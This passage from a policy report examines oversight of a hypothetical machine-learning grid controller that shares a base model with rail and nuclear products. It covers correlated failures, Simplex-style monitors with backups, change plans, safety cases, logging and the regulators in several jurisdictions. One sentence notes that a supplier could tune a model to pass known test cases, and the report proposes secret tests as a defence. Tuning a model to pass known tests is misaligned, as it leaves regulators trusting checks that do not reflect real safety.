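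Progress on the rest is slower. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Parliament has not yet created the Commission. The official summary of the UK Parliament's *Energy Independence Bill* (2026), introduced on 4 November, covers radioactive waste but does not mention the Commission.

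ONR is also revising the principles its inspectors use to assess safety cases, with the final version expected in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). These principles will affect how inspectors judge a plant's AI, whether or not Britain passes an AI law.

### What this implies for a separate AI authority

The Winfrith case is a reasonable warning about adding an AI authority to nuclear regulation. If the authority required its own permit for a pump controller that ONR had already assessed, the company might repeat its paperwork without making the pump safer. Under the taskforce's rule of one regulator per hazard, ONR would remain responsible for the controller, because the danger comes from the reactor and AI is only one possible cause of an accident.

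But ONR's trials show why it needs outside expertise. A machine learning specialist would quickly ask why the weld system's tests included no normal welds, while a radiographer might not. ONR got some of that expertise from the University of York without creating another authority. A new authority would also have to recruit from a small pool of specialists, and the taskforce found that nuclear regulators and companies already have too few experienced staff.

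The review is much weaker evidence about gaps, because it was set up to examine cost and delay. The proposed Commission could settle a dispute between two nuclear regulators that both want to examine an AI system, but it would have no role in overseeing a voltage controller that uses machine learning on the ordinary grid.

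## One autonomous controller under several authorities

In this section's hypothetical example, a regional electricity company buys a machine-learning controller that adjusts transformers, batteries and switches every ten seconds. It keeps voltages within limits and steers power away from overloaded lines without anyone approving each command. The supplier retrains it every month on new measurements.

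The supplier started from another company's base model, which has learned how electrical equipment responds to commands. Two other manufacturers use the same model. One makes software that decides how much braking energy a train feeds back into its overhead line. The other makes a nuclear plant's generator voltage controller, which is part of the balance of plant. Grid, rail and nuclear regulators therefore oversee products built on the same model, but none of them regulates the company that makes it.

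### What grid operators let AI do

This controller goes beyond what most grid operators allow. They mainly use AI to forecast, spot problems and advise staff.

Most publications in 2024 described research and early trials. In *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2024) surveyed research on eight kinds of grid task, from detecting faults to forecasting demand, and wanted people to be able to check the results and stay engaged. The US grid operator PJM concluded from its own trials that AI would not reach its full potential "overnight" (*Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) also published a white paper on AI in grid operations that year.

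*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, gave a fuller account a year later. It found that California's grid operator was testing an assistant that reads outage reports and picks out the important information. The Southwest Power Pool, another grid operator, was developing a tool to speed up its 18-to-27-month studies of how new power stations would affect the grid, but neither tool operates equipment.

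The example closest to automatic control was at the utility Entergy Louisiana. Its system uses smart-meter data to predict which transformers will fail, and can reroute power automatically. It has reportedly prevented 536 outages. That figure may include outages prevented by conventional automatic switches, which utilities used long before AI, so it is weak evidence of how well AI can control a network.

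The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages 90% of the state's electricity demand, was more cautious. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two current uses of machine learning. One tool forecasts how much charge batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will use, and the other looks for unusual market prices.

Interest has grown since then. Larson (2026) reported in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools for managing the grid and supporting operators in real time. New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and sees a risk in their "growing dependency" on it, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

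There are reasons for caution about full autonomy. Stewart and colleagues gave autonomous grid control their highest rating for the consequences of an attack or failure, but rated the consequences of doing without it as only moderate. They rated the consequences of doing without AI for fault detection as high. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements of severity and don't estimate the likelihood of failure. The researchers also expect the grid to become harder for people to run unaided as it grows more complex, which would strengthen the case for autonomy.

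### Why the controller is hard to oversee

A learned controller is least reliable in conditions missing from its training data. Utilities have few records of rare faults, so developers often use simulations to fill the gaps. Stewart and colleagues warn that simulations leave out situations the researchers never considered, and that their inaccuracies can total about 10%. Their example voltage limit is 5% either side of normal. If a simulator's voltages were wrong by 10%, a command that looked safe in training could push the real voltage well past the limit.

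Monthly retraining may not solve this. A controller that works well keeps voltages near the middle of their range, so its recent data contain few examples of voltages close to the limit. Retraining mostly on those data could make it worse in emergencies while its everyday results improve. If operators repeatedly correct the controller during brief disturbances, it may also learn to avoid the settings that keep the grid most stable.

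The electricity company may not know that the model has changed. A NERC security standard, CIP-010, requires utilities to record the software on their more important control systems and authorise changes to it. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a September 2026 blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, points out that a supplier's update can change how an AI tool behaves without changing that record. This could happen if the model runs on the supplier's server and the utility's record lists only the program that connects to it.

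The controller also acts too fast for people to review each command. It makes 8,640 decisions a day. At one minute per decision, an engineer would need 18 eight-hour shifts to check one day's decisions, and the controller would act several more times during each check.

A high success rate can also be misleading at this speed. Stewart and colleagues suggest, as an example, that an AI could move from advice to automatic control once 99% of its recommendations prove correct in a pilot. For this controller, a 1% error rate would mean 86 wrong commands a day. Most might be harmless, but the company needs to know how much harm the worst ones could do.

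### One fault in three sectors

Suppose an update to the base model makes it misinterpret readings from a frozen sensor, which keeps repeating its last value. The grid controller receives a slightly low voltage reading that doesn't change in response to its commands, so it keeps raising the real voltage until a transformer disconnects. The train software feeds too much energy into the overhead line. Protective equipment cuts off the electric brakes, and the driver stops the train with the mechanical ones. At the nuclear plant, the generator's voltage rises until a relay disconnects the generator and the reactor shuts down.

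The protective equipment works each time, and nobody is hurt. The grid company records a transformer fault, the railway a delay and the nuclear plant an unplanned shutdown. All three events look fairly ordinary, so no regulator has much reason to contact the others.

A shared model makes such coincidences much more likely. If each product gave a dangerous command once in ten years for unrelated reasons, all three would do so in the same month about once in 1.7 million months. If a tenth of these failures came from base-model updates that affected all three products in the same month, all three would fail together about once in 1,200 months, or once a century. The beta-factor formula describes the same effect for two reviewers with a shared blind spot.

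Equipment at different sites has failed at the same time before. In August 2016 a wildfire caused faults on power lines in southern California, and about 1,200 megawatts of solar power stopped reaching the grid. NERC found that many of the inverters had misread the brief disturbance as a dangerous drop in frequency. NERC could connect the failures because they happened on one grid at almost the same moment.

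In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines, hospitals and banks. The common cause was clear within hours because the computers stopped working. A fault that makes a model sometimes push voltages too high would be much harder to trace.

AI could spread widely through a single supplier. Stewart and colleagues report that Itron, which makes smart meters, is adding processors that can run AI to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices. Voltage control is one possible use. They also warn that AI systems responding in the same way at the same time could destabilise the grid, even if each response is reasonable on its own.

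### A backup controller

One way to limit the damage is to pair the learned controller with a simpler one that engineers can verify. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed this approach, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. It works in four steps:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. A separate monitor calculates how far the voltage could move before the backup could bring it under control.
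3. If the voltage would stay within its limits, the equipment carries out the command.
4. If it might not, the monitor rejects the command and gives control to the backup, which follows fixed rules.

Engineers can check the fixed rules mathematically or by testing every relevant combination of conditions. They don't need to prove that the learned controller is safe, because the monitor blocks any command from which the backup could not recover.

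The monitor has to act before the voltage reaches its limit. The highest voltage at which it can wait is:

switching voltage = upper limit − r(t + d) − e

Here r is the fastest plausible rise in voltage, t is the time the backup needs to stop the rise, d is the time between checks and e is the measurement error. Suppose the limit is 105% of normal voltage and the voltage could rise by 0.1 percentage points a second. The backup needs 20 seconds, the monitor checks every two seconds and the measurement error is 0.5 points. The monitor must switch to the backup at 102.3% (105 − 0.1 × 22 − 0.5).

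If the voltage could rise twice as fast, the switching point would fall to 100.1%. The backup would then be in control much of the time, so the learned controller would provide little benefit. The company would need a faster backup, such as a battery that can respond within a second or two.

The calculation depends on r, which is hard to estimate because voltages can rise much faster than usual in a cascade like the one in Spain and Portugal. If engineers based r on ordinary days, the backup would act too late in a cascade. The monitor also needs its own sensors, or it would rely on the same wrong reading from the frozen sensor in the example.

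Engineers also have to check that the backup's action is safe in the circumstances. The Cruise car was carrying out a fallback manoeuvre when it dragged a pedestrian. The grid controller cannot simply switch off, because the grid always needs some form of voltage control.

Recent evidence for this approach is mostly expert recommendations. Stewart and colleagues recommend a rule-based backup and a manual override, and report that some utilities use a "watchdog" to check the AI's input data and processing time. The researchers who advised Britain's nuclear regulator in 2026 also saw promise in combining AI with conventional technology. Neither source gives figures for how often a backup on a real grid took over in time.

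The Idaho researchers also suggest that utilities could relax some checks as they come to trust the AI. Relaxing the monitor would be a mistake, because months of normal operation provide little evidence of how the AI would behave in the rare conditions the monitor is there to handle.

### Changes approved in advance

A regulator that had to approve every monthly version would do 12 reviews a year for this product. It could instead approve a plan for future changes and let the supplier release any version that stayed within it. The US Food and Drug Administration already does this for medical devices that use AI, and issued final guidance on such plans in December 2024.

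The EU AI Act allows something similar. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but a change that the supplier planned and documented in its first assessment does not count as one. A plan for the grid controller might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Hypothetical content |
|---|---|
| What may change | The model's internal values, after training on new measurements |
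| What needs new approval | The base model, the equipment it controls, the voltage limits, the monitor and the backup |
| Tests | 500 recorded and simulated disturbances, some of which the supplier has never seen |
| Passing standard | No voltage outside the limits, and no more backup takeovers than with the current version |
| Release | One week of giving advice only, then one substation, then the whole network |
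| Reversal | Staff can restore the previous version within a minute |

The rule on base models matters most for the other two sectors because a new base model could introduce the same fault into grids, trains and a nuclear plant. Monthly retraining on local data affects only one network.

The tests should include cases the supplier has not seen, because the supplier could tune the model to pass any cases it knows. The electricity company or an independent laboratory could keep these cases secret and replace some of them each year.

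Frequent retraining creates more chances for a mistake. Suppose one version in 20 has a dangerous fault and tests catch 90% of these. Over five years of monthly retraining, the chance that at least one dangerous version passes the tests is 26%. Yearly retraining lowers that chance to 2.5%, but the model would adapt more slowly to changes such as a new solar farm.

Monthly retraining is also hard to combine with a long trial. Stewart and colleagues recommend running AI in "shadow mode" for some months, where it makes suggestions while people still make the decisions. The supplier would replace each monthly version before such a trial ended. Stewart and colleagues suggest retraining or rechecking models perhaps once a year or after major changes to the system, which would leave time for the trial. The supplier would need to show that monthly updates improve results enough to justify the extra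 risk.

Waymo's construction-zone update, which no regulator tested and which failed within months, shows why each change needs testing before release.

### Safety cases

A safety case for this controller would have to show that the limits are right, that the backup can keep voltages within them, that the monitor will switch in time and that the tests will catch a bad update. It would also need to cover the neighbouring networks. The Idaho report mentions a RAND study which found that decisions can become misaligned when some grid operators have AI assistance and others do not. For example, staff at a neighbouring company might lower voltages by hand just as the controller raises them.

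Operating experience cannot provide enough evidence that each version is safe. To show with 95% confidence that the controller gives a dangerous command no more than once in ten years, the supplier would need about 30 years of operation without a dangerous command. A hundred identical controllers could accumulate that much operation in less than four months, but by then the supplier would have retrained them three times.

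The safety case should therefore rely mainly on the limits, the monitor and the backup, which stay the same. The supplier could then add new test results each month without rewriting the whole argument. An assessor would need to examine the unchanging parts very carefully once, then check that later versions had not affected them.

Regulators already use safety cases for driverless cars in California and nuclear sites in Britain. In a safety case, the developer has to state what each test is supposed to prove. This makes it easier to find omissions such as the lack of normal welds in the British weld-checking tests.

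There is no standard method of testing AI for all grid conditions, so a safety case still depends on the reviewer's judgement. If two assessors disagreed about whether the same controller was safe, they would have no agreed test to settle the matter.

### Logs

An investigator would need to know what the controller measured and proposed, what the equipment did, and whether the monitor or a person intervened. Each log entry should also identify the versions of the controller and the base model. Otherwise, investigators could not tell whether the grid, the railway and the nuclear plant were running the same base model when they had problems.

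The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for this system. If a fault appeared in a July heatwave, the company could already have deleted the logs from the previous July, which would show whether an earlier version handled the same conditions better. Storage is cheap enough to keep all the logs. If the controller uses 500 measurements every ten seconds, they take up about 13 gigabytes a year.

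Logs can also reveal a problem before it causes damage. If the backup normally takes control three times a month and a new version raises that to 30, the company should restore the old version even if every voltage has stayed within its limits. Waymo's closed-lane incidents, which caused no crashes, show why such near misses are worth recording.

US grid rules focus instead on security records. NERC's security standards require utilities to log events such as failed logins on important systems. Investigators could use those logs to help identify a hacker, but not to find out why a model set the wrong voltage.

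### Who would do what

The table's EU answers assume that the grid controller counts as high-risk, which is uncertain, and that the supplier first sells it after the high-risk duties begin in December 2027. In the US column, FRA stands for the Federal Railroad Administration.

| Question | European Union | United States | Where Korea or Britain differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves first use? | The supplier assesses the grid controller itself. Rail and nuclear authorities apply their own rules. | Nobody outside the company approves the grid controller. The railway and the nuclear plant make the first judgement about theirs. | In Britain, an independent assessor examines significant railway changes. |
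| Who approves a retrained version? | The supplier, if the change is within its documented plan | The grid company, under its own procedures | Britain's nuclear regulator reviews the most important changes at a plant. |
| Who sees operating data? | The grid company and often the supplier. The AI authority can demand the logs. | The grid company and often the supplier. NERC and federal energy regulators can demand data. | Korea's science ministry can investigate the supplier. |
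| Who can order a stop? | The AI authority for the grid controller, and sector regulators for the other two | A reliability coordinator can order the grid company to act. The FRA and NRC have powers over the other two. | Korea's science ministry can order a supplier to suspend a violation. |
| Who receives the incident report? | Possibly the AI, energy and cybersecurity authorities for the grid, and sector authorities for the rest | The Department of Energy and NERC for the grid, the FRA for trains and the NRC for the plant | Britain has no AI authority to report to. |
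| Who would notice one fault in all three sectors? | Probably only the base-model company | Probably only the base-model company | Korea's science ministry has the widest view, but it is incomplete. |

#### First use and retraining

In both the EU and the US, the grid controller could enter service without an outside engineer examining it. The EU supplier would have to document its training data, tests and planned changes, and an authority could later check whether the supplier had followed its plan. A US grid company could keep the same records voluntarily. Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the US electricity industry, and noted that many smaller utilities face less regulation than large ones.

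The nuclear product would usually get more attention, because a US plant would have to judge under the NRC's rules whether the new generator controller and each later version needed approval. Part 53, the new reactor rules, would not settle how much training data is enough.

#### Stopping the controller

In an emergency, the control room has to act first. An AI authority might take days or weeks to investigate a supplier, which is too slow when a voltage is rising. US reliability coordinators, which oversee the grid across several companies' territories, can order a grid company to act immediately. They could tell it to lower the voltage without knowing that AI had caused the problem.

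These orders would not affect the other two products, so trains and the nuclear plant would continue to use the same faulty base model even if the grid company switched off its controller. An EU authority could also make the supplier withdraw the controller from other grid companies, but it would have no such power over the train software, which comes under rail law.

#### Reports that nobody connects

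The nuclear plant would probably produce the best report. US plants normally have to notify the NRC within four hours if a running reactor shuts down automatically, and must usually file a detailed report within 60 days. That report might identify the generator controller as the cause. However, if a train lost its electric brakes and stopped safely, the railroad might not have to file an accident report.

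The EU's AI Office would not automatically have all the information, because EU lawmakers excluded AI in infrastructure and regulated products from its exclusive powers over AI systems. But the Commission supervises general-purpose models, so it might notice a shared fault if the base model were one of these. A model trained only to predict how electrical equipment behaves would probably not count as general-purpose.

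Under the amended AI Act, the grid supplier must have a written agreement with the base-model company, which commits the company to providing the information and technical access the supplier needs to comply with the Act. This duty does not apply if the company releases a specialised model under a free and open-source licence. The Act gives the train manufacturer no equivalent right, because only a few of its provisions apply to Section B products.

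Even with an agreement, the Act does not clearly require the base-model company to tell the grid supplier about a fault that a train manufacturer has found. The three customers could negotiate contracts that require notice of any dangerous fault within 24 hours. But the base-model company might not know that the three incidents were connected unless its customers reported them.

Korea's science ministry comes closest to having a view of all three sectors. But nuclear suppliers can mostly follow nuclear rules instead of the AI law, and the ministry might not receive a report of a minor failure.

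Adding a field for the base model's name and version to incident forms would help in any of these countries. Someone with no training in AI could then search a shared database for other incidents involving the same model. Operators would need to know which model they were using, so suppliers would have to tell them.

### Knowledge of the plant and knowledge of the model

| Task | Knowledge of the plant or network | Knowledge of the model |
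|---|---|---|
| Set limits and estimate how fast voltages can rise | Essential | Little needed |
| Verify the backup controller | Essential | Little needed |
| Choose the rare conditions to test | Essential | Useful |
| Check whether the training data cover those conditions | Useful | Essential |
| Find out how retraining has changed the controller's behaviour | Useful | Essential |
| Trace a fault to the base model | Useful | Essential |
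| Judge how dangerous the fault is | Essential | Useful |
| Decide how to run the equipment without AI | Essential | Little needed |

AI specialists could do much of the work on the base model once for all three sectors, such as testing how it responds to frozen sensors and comparing each new version with the last. They could not decide how much time the backup needs, because that depends on the equipment and would differ between a power network, a train and a nuclear plant.

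Some mistakes are easy to miss without knowledge of both data science and power grids. Stewart and colleagues give the example of a zero in a utility's sensor data, which may mean the sensor is offline. A data scientist who took it for a real measurement could train the controller to respond to a voltage drop that never happened. A grid engineer would probably recognise what the zero meant, but might not know that the supplier's software had already replaced it with an estimate before training the model.
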